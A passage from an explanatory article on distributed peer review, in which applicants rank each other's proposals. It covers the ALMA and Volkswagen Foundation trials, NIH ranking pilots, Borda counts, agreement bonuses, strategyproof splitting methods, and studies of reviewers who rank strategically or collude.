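ALMA's new system left most broad patterns unchanged. Proposals from North America and Europe did better than average under both systems. Proposals from East Asia did better under distributed review than before, but only from its second year. ALMA also began hiding applicants' names when it changed the review, so the cause isn't clear. When reviewers judged one another's written comments without knowing who wrote them, they rated 54% as high quality and 10% as low. Students' comments were rated about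 as highly as those of senior researchers.

### Tests by research funders

The US National Institute of Food and Agriculture tried distributed review in 2016, and Singh Chawla reported that the resulting rankings didn't differ significantly from those of the agency's standard process. The agency had not adopted the method by 2020, although its chief of staff called it an option for the future. Singh Chawla doesn't give the number of proposals or the rule for combining the reviews. Without the number of proposals, it is hard to judge how strong this evidence is, since a small trial could miss a large difference.

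More recently, Science's *Should grant applicants judge competitors' proposals?* covered two tests by research funders. One funder, the Volkswagen Foundation (a private German organisation independent of the carmaker), sent the same proposals to a panel and to the applicants. Each applicant scored four or five proposals, and the foundation averaged the scores after removing outliers, so this wasn't a Borda count either.

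Benson Marshall, Butters and colleagues (2025) reported in *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding?* that the applicants recommended ten proposals and the panel eleven, but only three were the same. The two methods agreed more at earlier stages. The panel shortlisted nine of the applicants' ten choices and discussed eight of them at its meeting. Both groups could recognise strong proposals, but they disagreed about which of them to fund.

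Distributed review took six weeks instead of 13 or 14, but reviewers spent a median total of 12.3 hours on each proposal, compared with 45 minutes to four hours under the panel. Applicants valued the additional feedback, and the foundation had kept the proposals short to limit the burden.

A different rule for combining the reviews would probably not have brought the two lists much closer. In Stafford's *Distributed Peer Review*, one of the project's researchers explains that repeating the distributed review with a new random assignment would very probably have selected different winners. The analysis suggested that no number of additional reviews would produce a stable order. That may well be true for any number of reviews a funder could realistically collect, but it is too strong as a general claim, because averaging the opinions of enough independent reviewers does produce a stable order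 unless two proposals are exactly equal.

Stafford suspects that some reviewers care most about methods and others about impact or the risk of failure. A Borda count removes differences in how people use a scale, but it can't remove this kind of disagreement. With lists of four or five, it would also have allowed only 13 or 21 possible totals, which would have left many proposals tied.

The Volkswagen Foundation expects distributed review to supplement panels for some types of funding rather than replace them completely. Stafford thinks it is best suited to calls where the applicants work in similar fields or must write for readers from several disciplines. It is less clear how it would work in an open call for all of medicine or the social sciences. If only one applicant studies Egyptian hieroglyphs, for example, no other applicant is an expert on that proposal.

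### Scores, ranks or both

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has compared ranking with scoring in real review panels. Its reviewers score applications on a nine-point scale, and NIH averages the scores. The half of the applications considered competitive receive scores from only about half of the scale, so many of them tie. Nakamura, Rubinstein and colleagues tested two remedies in *Testing of 2 Application Ranking Approaches at the National Institutes of Health*.

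In 32 panels with 836 applications, reviewers ranked the ten best applications at the end of the meeting. These rankings often contradicted the scores. Reviewers generally agreed on the best two or three applications, but disagreed more about those with poorer scores. Most liked ranking but were more hesitant to recommend it over the existing system.

In 39 other panels with 1,371 applications, reviewers could raise or lower a score by half a point. This option halved the number of ties, and 72% of the reviewers wanted NIH to adopt it. NIH decided to test it further.

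Neither result shows which method is more accurate. A reviewer's ranking may contradict their scores because they ranked carelessly, or because they scored the first applications before hearing about the later ones and could compare them all properly only at the end. Half points can break a tie between applications that don't really differ in quality. A better test would give the same applications to two separate panels and check which method produced more similar results. The pilot also didn't test the Borda count, since Nakamura and colleagues compared reviewers' rankings with their scores but didn't report a combined ranking.

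A suggested method known as "score, then rank" is based on the order of steps in the first pilot. Reviewers first score all the proposals, then rank a few of the best, and the organiser uses both the scores and the ranks. The simplest version sorts the proposals by average score and breaks ties with a Borda count. If two proposals average 2.0, and four of five reviewers rank the first above the second, the first is placed higher. A more elaborate version fits a statistical model to the scores and ranks together, so a clear preference in the rankings can also outweigh a tiny difference in average score.

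Scores show the gaps between proposals and their overall quality, which ranks leave out. Ranks can then separate proposals with tied scores. In a distributed review, scores could also help identify proposals that lost Borda points only because they were on a strong list, if reviewers use the scale in roughly the same way.

Asking reviewers for both scores and ranks takes little extra time, because they have already read the proposals. The organiser needs a policy for a reviewer who scores proposal A above proposal B but ranks B above A. The easiest is to have the software point out the contradiction before the reviewer submits. NSF's pilot collected ratings as well as ranks but used only the ranks in its Borda count, and left the programme director to consider the rest.

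### Proposals near the funding line

Merrifield and Saari expected the best proposals to succeed and the worst to fail under almost any reasonable procedure. They called the middling proposals a "penumbra", whose fate is fairly arbitrary. ALMA's figures give a rough idea of the penumbra's size, if a proposal's position depends on the plain average of its ten ranks.

If a proposal's ten ranks typically have a standard deviation of 2.63 places, their average has a standard error of 2.63/√10, or 0.83 of a place. Ranks from 1 to 10 have a variance of 8.25. About 6.9 of this (2.63²) comes from reviewers disagreeing about the same proposal, and the remaining 1.3 or so comes from real differences in how the reviewers as a whole rank the proposals. Averaging ten ranks reduces the variance from disagreement to 0.69, so about a third of the variance in the averages (0.69 out of 2.0) is due to chance.

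ALMA accepts about 240 of 1,700 proposals. If the averages follow a bell curve, about a quarter of all proposals are within one standard error of the funding line, which is more than ALMA can accept. Averages of ten whole numbers change in steps of 0.1, so more than 20 proposals would tie at the line. A second, independent set of reviewers would choose only about half of the same 240.

The next table uses the same assumptions and gives the chance that the proposal with the better average would also be ahead if a very large number of similar reviewers ranked both.

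| Difference between two average ranks | Chance that the leader is really ahead |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 63% |
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 92% |

A difference of 0.1 could decide who gets telescope time, but choosing on that basis is hardly better than tossing a coin. The consultant Alison Hatt, who studied review practices for a research facility, therefore recommends a partial lottery, as Physics Today reported. A facility would accept the best proposals, reject the worst, and draw lots among the rest. Facilities had not adopted this by 2024, but more research funders now use lotteries to decide between proposals that reviewers can't separate, according to Nature's *When the best decision is no decision* (2026).

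The accuracy lost by using a lottery depends on how many proposals it includes. Among proposals whose averages differ by 0.1 or 0.2, a lottery picks the better one almost as often as a ranking does, and it is easier to defend than a falsely precise ranking. If it includes proposals a full place apart, it reduces the chance of picking the better one from 75% to 50%.

Stafford objects that funders could respond to the same uncertainty by improving the review. Reviewers might agree more with better training, or if the funder asked them to identify the proposals that can't work, perhaps the bottom tenth, instead of the most exciting ones. ALMA's data partly support this. The spread of ranks is about 2.8 places for middling proposals, 2.1 for the best and 1.9 for the bottom 5%. But some of this pattern is automatic, since a proposal can only have a very good or very bad average if most of its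 ranks are similar.

A committee can also re-examine the proposals near the cutoff. This is a better use of its time than rereading the whole pool, and it can consider things that ranks leave out, such as whether two proposals would make nearly the same observations. To keep the committee from picking its favourites, the organiser should decide before the count how wide a band of scores the committee may reconsider.

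## Reviewers who compete with the people they rank

In distributed review, applicants rank the proposals of people they are competing with. An applicant can't give points to her own proposal, but she can withhold them from a rival.

### What one false list can do

Suppose a group has 32 proposals and each applicant ranks seven, so first place on a list is worth 6 points and the highest possible total is 42. Ana's proposal has 29 points. The strongest proposal on her own list, R, has 27 points from its other six reviewers. If Ana ranks R first, as it deserves, R finishes with 33 points and beats her proposal. If she swaps R with the weakest proposal on her list, R stays at 27 and hers finishes ahead. The weak proposal gains 6 points, but if it was far behind, it still finishes below hers.

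One list can therefore move a score by 6 points, a seventh of the scale. If the totals in the group run from 5 to 37, neighbors are one point apart on average, so a 6-point change moves a proposal about six places. But Ana ranks only seven of her 31 rivals, so most of those just ahead of her are probably not on her list. She also has to guess the totals. If she moves R to the bottom without swapping it with the proposal there, the other six proposals on her list gain a point each, and one of them might overtake her.

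ALMA drops each proposal's worst rank, which helps protect a proposal from a dishonest reviewer if the other reviewers all like it, but not if they are divided. If one of ten reviewers falsely ranks a proposal last instead of first, its plain average rank rises by 0.9. ALMA drops the false rank, but then has to keep the worst honest one, which it would otherwise have dropped. If that rank is 4, the average of the remaining nine rises by only 3/9, or 0.33. If another reviewer has honestly ranked the proposal tenth, the average rises by 9/9, or 1, which is slightly more than without the rule.

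The theorem that the Borda count is the best type-ordering rule assumes that reviewers report what they believe and that their beliefs are correct. If some reviewers lie, they may rank a proposal last because it is a threat. A rule fitted to honest mistakes doesn't solve this. For example, the best rule for Mallows errors puts (1,1,1,1,1,6) above (1,1,1,1,1,2), so a reviewer can hurt a rival with five first places more by ranking it second than by ranking it sixth.

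### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that no reasonable voting rule is completely safe from tactical voting. Suppose a rule picks one winner from the voters' rankings without using chance, at least three candidates can win, and voters may have any preferences. Unless the rule always follows the same voter's ranking, a voter can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

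Merrifield and Saari put this more strongly, writing that tactical voting can "always" subvert a fair system with more than two outcomes. Every such system can be subverted in some elections, but not in all of them. The theorem doesn't show how often a false ranking would help, how much it would change the result, or whether a voter could know enough about the other ballots to find one that would help.

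The theorem also doesn't rule out honest peer review. It covers voters who may care about any difference between the outcomes, but many applicants care mostly about whether their own proposal succeeds. If their rankings can't affect that, they have little to gain by lying. An organiser can therefore encourage honest rankings by rewarding them or by preventing applicants' rankings from affecting their own proposals' chances.

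### A bonus for agreeing with the group

Merrifield and Saari chose to reward good reviewers. They saw nothing odd in this, because observatories already give guaranteed observing time to astronomers who build instruments for them.

The version that NSF used in its 2013 pilot compares each reviewer's order with the group's order of the same seven proposals. Q is the sum, over all seven proposals, of the difference between a proposal's places in the two orders, ignoring the sign. It is 0 when the orders match and reaches its maximum, Qmax = 6 + 4 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 4 + 6 = 24, when the reviewer reverses the group's order.

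NSF's letter to applicants works through a reviewer who submits D, A, E, G, F, B, C when the group's order is A to G:

| Proposal | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group's place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Reviewer's place | 2 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Difference | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The differences add up to Q = 18. The reviewer's own proposal then receives a bonus of

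2a × (Qmax − Q)/Qmax,

where a is the average gap between neighboring scores, calculated as the highest score minus the lowest, divided by the number of proposals. Here the bonus is 2a × 6/24, or half a gap. A perfect list earns two gaps and a reversed one nothing.

A reviewer who ranks seven proposals at random has an average Q of 16, which gives a bonus of two thirds of an average gap, more than the reviewer in NSF's example receives. NSF described the largest bonus, two average gaps, as a move of two places. It could lift a proposal in the middle of the ranking past more than two others, because scores usually lie closer together there than at the ends.

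In Ana's group, the average gap is one point. If she ranks honestly and agrees perfectly with the group, her 29 points become 31. If she swaps R with the weakest proposal, Q = 12, as long as R is still the best of the seven in the group's order. Her bonus then falls to one point and her total to 30. R has 27 points and can reach at most 29, so the swap still puts her ahead. But losing a bonus point drops her about one place on average, which cancels the place she took from R. The bonus therefore removes most of the gain from a blind attack, but not from an attack on the one rival who would otherwise take the last award.

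NSF's scheme was milder than Merrifield and Saari's original proposal, which would also have moved the worst reviewers down, by as much as ten places in a field of 100. Merrifield and Saari suggested comparing each reviewer's list with a group order calculated without it. Otherwise, her list helps set the standard it is judged against, and with seven reviews per proposal, its influence isn't negligible.

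### Agreement on the wrong order

Reviewers earn the bonus by predicting the group's ranking, and NSF told them to do this instead of following their own preferences. Critics compared this to the economist John Maynard Keynes's beauty contest, in which people win by choosing the faces they expect others to choose. If all the reviewers expect the group to favor applicants from famous universities and rank that way themselves, their lists agree and they all earn large bonuses. A reviewer who reads carefully and finds that an unknown applicant has the best proposal loses part of her bonus if she ranks it first.

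Predictions also contain less information than independent judgments, because reviewers who all guess what the others will think may make the same mistake, and shared mistakes don't cancel when the organiser adds up the points.

Merrifield and Saari's remedy is to tell every reviewer to favor exciting speculative work. This helps only if reviewers expect each other to follow the instruction and can guess which speculative proposals the others will find exciting.

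The bonus also does little to reward careful reading when honest reviewers disagree. Carpenter and Corvillón found 56% to 57% agreement between ALMA reviewers. At that rate, an honest reviewer would probably agree with the group's order on 60% to 68% of pairs. On a list of seven, this gives an average Q of roughly 11 to 13 and a bonus of about one gap. A careful reviewer's bonus would then be less than half a gap larger than that of a reviewer who ranked at random.

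### Naghizadeh and Liu's analysis

Before the pilot began, Naghizadeh and Liu (2013), in *Incentives, Quality, and Risks*, simulated 25 applicants who each ranked seven proposals, with funding for the top 15%. In most of their tests, all reviewers could rank correctly, their only conflict of interest was with their own proposal, and the lists were random. They numbered the proposals from 1 (worst) to 25 (best), so number 21 was on the borderline for funding.

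In the first case, applicant 21 reversed her list. Without a bonus, this raised her chance of funding by as much as 30 percentage points. With NSF's bonus, it lowered her chance by about 8 percentage points, so she did better by ranking honestly.

Their formulas show who benefits from a reversal. With N proposals and honest reviewers, proposal i can expect a score of (i − 1)/(N − 1) on a scale from 0 to 1. If e of its m reviewers reverse their lists, this becomes

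(1 − e/m) × (i − 1)/(N − 1) + (e/m) × (N − i)/(N − 1).

Reversing one list out of seven lowers proposal 23's expected score from 0.92 to 0.80. It also raises the scores of weak proposals, so an applicant near the bottom who reversed her list would only help her closest rivals. But applicants don't know their own positions, and one near the bottom had little chance of funding anyway.

A reversed list is the easiest lie to punish through the bonus, because it has the highest possible Q. Ana's swap lowers the bonus by only half as much. Naghizadeh and Liu state that they did not show honesty to be an equilibrium, in which no applicant could gain from any kind of lie while the others were honest.

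The bonus also caused some errors. In the simulation, even perfect reviewers earned unequal bonuses, although NSF had argued that if everyone reviewed excellently, all proposals would move up equally and the order would not change. Some proposals faced weak competition and finished too high in the group's order, so a reviewer who ranked them correctly seemed to be wrong. The unequal bonuses changed the chances of proposals near the funding line by about 4 percentage points. Applicants with strong proposals but poor judgment as reviewers also lost some of their chance of funding.

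Pairs of applicants working together were a much bigger problem. In one test, applicant 18 put applicant 20 first and reversed the rest of the list. This raised 20's chance by nearly 30 percentage points and lowered 18's own by only about 0.3, because 18 had little chance to begin with. The favor is possible only if 18 reviews 20, which has a probability of 7/24, or 29%. Before the organiser hands out the lists, 20's expected gain is therefore about 9 points. Someone could even have an ally submit a weak proposal just to get a list to rank.

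Naghizadeh and Liu also tested a proposal that divides honest reviewers, with half likely to rank it five places too high and half five places too low. This division hurt strong proposals and helped weaker ones. Proposal 23 would normally succeed, so the high rankings add little, but the low ones can make it fail. Proposal 17 would normally fail, so the high rankings can help it more than the low ones hurt it. Reviewers of such a proposal also lose part of their bonuses just because they disagree with each other.

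Merrifield and Saari wrote in 2009 that reviewers who marked down a competitor would hurt their own chances when their lists disagreed with everyone else's. The simulation supports this for a lone applicant who reverses a list, but not for allies. NSF did not adopt Merrifield and Saari's original plan to exclude the most deviant reviewers. That plan would probably catch applicant 18's list, but it would be less likely to catch someone who moves an ally to the top and ranks the others honestly.

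Naghizadeh and Liu concluded that the bonus does more good than harm against applicants who cheat alone, but is too weak to stop agreements between applicants to cheat together. They suggested forbidding any two applicants from reviewing each other and having an expert panel check the highest-ranked proposals. An organiser could also reward good reviewers by giving them fewer reviews in later rounds, which wouldn't affect the ranking.

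### Making it impossible to affect one's own result

A safer approach is to split the applicants at random into two halves and have each half rank only the other half's proposals. The organiser runs a separate Borda count for each half and merges the two rankings by a fixed pattern, such as taking one proposal from each in turn. Ana's list affects only the order of proposals in the other half. Her own place depends on how the other half ranks her proposal and on the pattern, so she can't improve it by submitting a false list.

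Methods with this property are called impartial or strategyproof. The drawback is that the fixed pattern treats both halves as equally strong. Suppose a funder can support six of 30 proposals and takes three from each half. Even if each half's ranking is perfect, all six awards go to the right proposals only if the random split put exactly three of the best six in each half, which happens 35% of the time. On average, 0.84 of the six awards go to the wrong proposal, or about one in seven. In a round like ALMA's, with 240 awards among 1,700 proposals, the average is only about 6 wrong awards. Splitting therefore misdirects a larger share of awards in a small pool, where a lone cheat also has more to gain.

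*On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) summarises several more elaborate methods. Noga Alon and colleagues used random groups to choose winners from nominations, and proved that the winners' support would not fall too far short of the best possible. David Kurokawa and colleagues designed a method for settings where each person reviews only a few others. It draws winners at random from the highest scorers and those who could have joined them by changing their own reviews. To keep everyone's chances independent of their own reviews, it sometimes has to select nobody, which few funders would accept.

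*Strategyproof Peer Selection*, by Aziz, Lev and colleagues, took NSF's pilot as one of its starting points. Its method, Dollar Partition, splits applicants into groups and gives each reviewer one imaginary dollar to divide among applicants in other groups. With three or more groups, a group that attracts more money receives more awards, so the method need not assume that all groups are equally strong. Rounding could produce too many winners, which a 2019 version corrected. In experiments, that version chose high-quality applicants more often and more consistently than the Kurokawa method.

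Xu and colleagues adapted the split to conferences, where a reviewer may have written several papers with different co-authors. Their method keeps each reviewer in the same half as all of their papers, so co-authors, and the co-authors of co-authors, must stay together. Among the 489 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2017, the largest connected cluster had 133 papers and 371 authors. Removing 50 of the 1,417 authors from the pool of reviewers reduced the largest cluster to 18 papers, which made the conference easy to divide.

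Xu and colleagues measured the loss of reviewer expertise on 911 papers from ICLR 2018, using a computer's estimate of how well each paper matched its reviewers' own publications. The average match fell from 0.0880 to 0.0782, or about 11%, because a split removes roughly half the possible reviewers for each paper. They didn't measure how many more papers would end up in the wrong order.

Their method also guarantees that the final ranking preserves a basic kind of agreement among reviewers. Suppose the papers fall into two sets, and every reviewer who saw papers from both prefers those in the first. The ranking then places a paper from the first set above one from the second whenever a reviewer has compared the two directly. The method first orders the papers to satisfy all such agreements, then uses a Borda count or another rule to decide the rest of the order.

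A stronger guarantee would be that whenever all the reviewers who compared two papers put them in the same order, the final ranking does too. This is usually impossible when each reviewer ranks only a few papers, even if nobody is strategic. If one reviewer ranks A above B, another B above C and a third C above A, each comparison is unanimous because only one person made it, but no ranking can match all three.

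When everyone ranks every paper, the Borda count easily meets the stronger guarantee. Xu and colleagues proved that no rule that meets it in this setting can also be strategyproof, even in the very weak sense that each reviewer is unable to affect the position of at least one paper. With two papers, a reviewer who can't move one can't move the other either, so her ranking has no effect. If no reviewer's ranking has any effect, the result is always the same, even when they all prefer the opposite order. The theorem also holds for more than two papers. A panel whose members rank everything, including their own work, therefore can't solve the problem by changing how it counts the rankings, and has to restrict who ranks what.

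A split removes only the motive to help oneself. Ana can still promote a friend or punish an enemy in the other half, unless the organiser knows about the relationship and treats it as a conflict of interest. She also has less reason to rank carefully, because her list can't help her. A split and an agreement bonus don't combine well, because the bonus would let her list affect her own result again.

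### How often reviewers rank strategically

Experiments show that people can quickly learn to manipulate a Borda count. In *Catch Me if I Can*, Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020) had 55 students at Carnegie Mellon University play a game with 20 players, each with a different value from 1 to 20. Each player saw the values of four others and ranked them, four others ranked each player, and a Borda count combined the rankings. The researchers told the students to improve their final positions by ranking dishonestly. For four rounds, the students played against computer players that always ranked honestly.

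In the first round, half of the strategies that the researchers could classify reversed the true order, which gains a player nothing on average across all positions. By the fourth round, 96% were versions of a better strategy, which ranks distant competitors at the top and the closest ones at the bottom. A player worth 10 who sees players worth 16, 12, 7 and 2 would rank them 2, 16, 7, 12. If everyone else is honest, this gives the player a higher expected position than honest ranking does, whatever the player's own position.

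In the fifth round, the students played against one another. Most kept the same strategy, and 16% adopted one designed to exploit it. Because the students knew the values exactly and had permission to cheat, the game doesn't show how many real reviewers would cheat. In a separate 2016 experiment on peer review of art, Stefano Balietti and colleagues found that "competition incentivizes reviewers to behave strategically". However, those reviewers gave scores, which are easier to manipulate than rankings.

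Stelmakh and colleagues also developed a test for strategic ranking. It measures how much each reviewer's list helps the reviewer's own item, compared with a random order of the same list. It then repeats the calculation many times with ownership of the items reassigned among the reviewers. If the real owners benefit unusually often, some of them are probably ranking strategically. Given the true order of the items, the test detected the manipulation 57% to 100% of the time in the first four rounds, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. Without the true order, it detected it no more than 17% of the time. In the fifth round, the test did poorly with or without the true order.

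The test assumes that reviewers' lists are random and that their honest mistakes are unrelated to their own work. Both assumptions are doubtful at an observatory that matches proposals to reviewers by expertise. A specialist may be harsher on proposals similar to her own because she notices more of their faults, and the test could wrongly flag this as sabotage.

There is little evidence from real funding rounds. Benson Marshall and colleagues wrote that gaming "did not appear to be a widespread issue" in the Volkswagen Foundation's trial, where the foundation removed outlying scores. They still considered it a risk and suggested splitting applicants into two pools when their proposals are similar. *Applicants as reviewers*, a study of the same trial, covered 140 proposals and 323 reviewers. Differences between reviewers explained 20% of the variation in scores, while differences between proposals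 explained only 9%. A reviewer who gave low scores to hurt rivals would have been hard to distinguish from a strict but honest one.

At ALMA, distributed reviewers agreed with one another about as often as panel members did before their discussions. This rough comparison suggests that large-scale sabotage is unlikely, but a small amount of strategic ranking could go unnoticed. If honest reviewers agreed on 56.5% of pairs and 5% of reviewers began reversing their lists, agreement would fall only to about 55.3%. More selective lies, like Ana's swap, would have even less effect.

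The most recent study, *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), simulated 6,660 conferences at which authors score one another's papers. When every author could submit the same number of papers, reviewers who only maximised their own acceptances sabotaged 10% of the time, and the total quality of the accepted papers fell by 1.5%. When authors with better past scores could submit more, these reviewers sabotaged 61% of the time, and total quality fell by 13.5%. Because these results come from a simulation, they show how incentives might work rather than how people behave.

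A reviewer who sabotages a rival alone usually gains little, because the freed place may go to anyone. In Li and colleagues' model, it goes to a random rejected paper. If several allies count one another's acceptances as their own, the expected gain grows in proportion to their number, while the risk of getting caught for each false review stays the same.

The chance of reviewing an ally depends on how the organiser assigns the lists. With R reviewers per proposal and A applicants, a particular ally reviews an applicant's proposal with probability R/(A − 1) if the lists are random. This probability is 23% in Ana's group of 32 and about 0.6% among 1,600 applicants with ten reviews each. But if the organiser chooses reviewers only from the 50 applicants in the same specialty, the probability rises to 20%.

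Letting reviewers request particular papers is riskier still. In a simulation with 10,000 reviewers, a ring of 20 got 0.243% of its papers accepted through collusion when the conference assigned papers at random, and 71% when it granted 30% of the members' requests to review one another.
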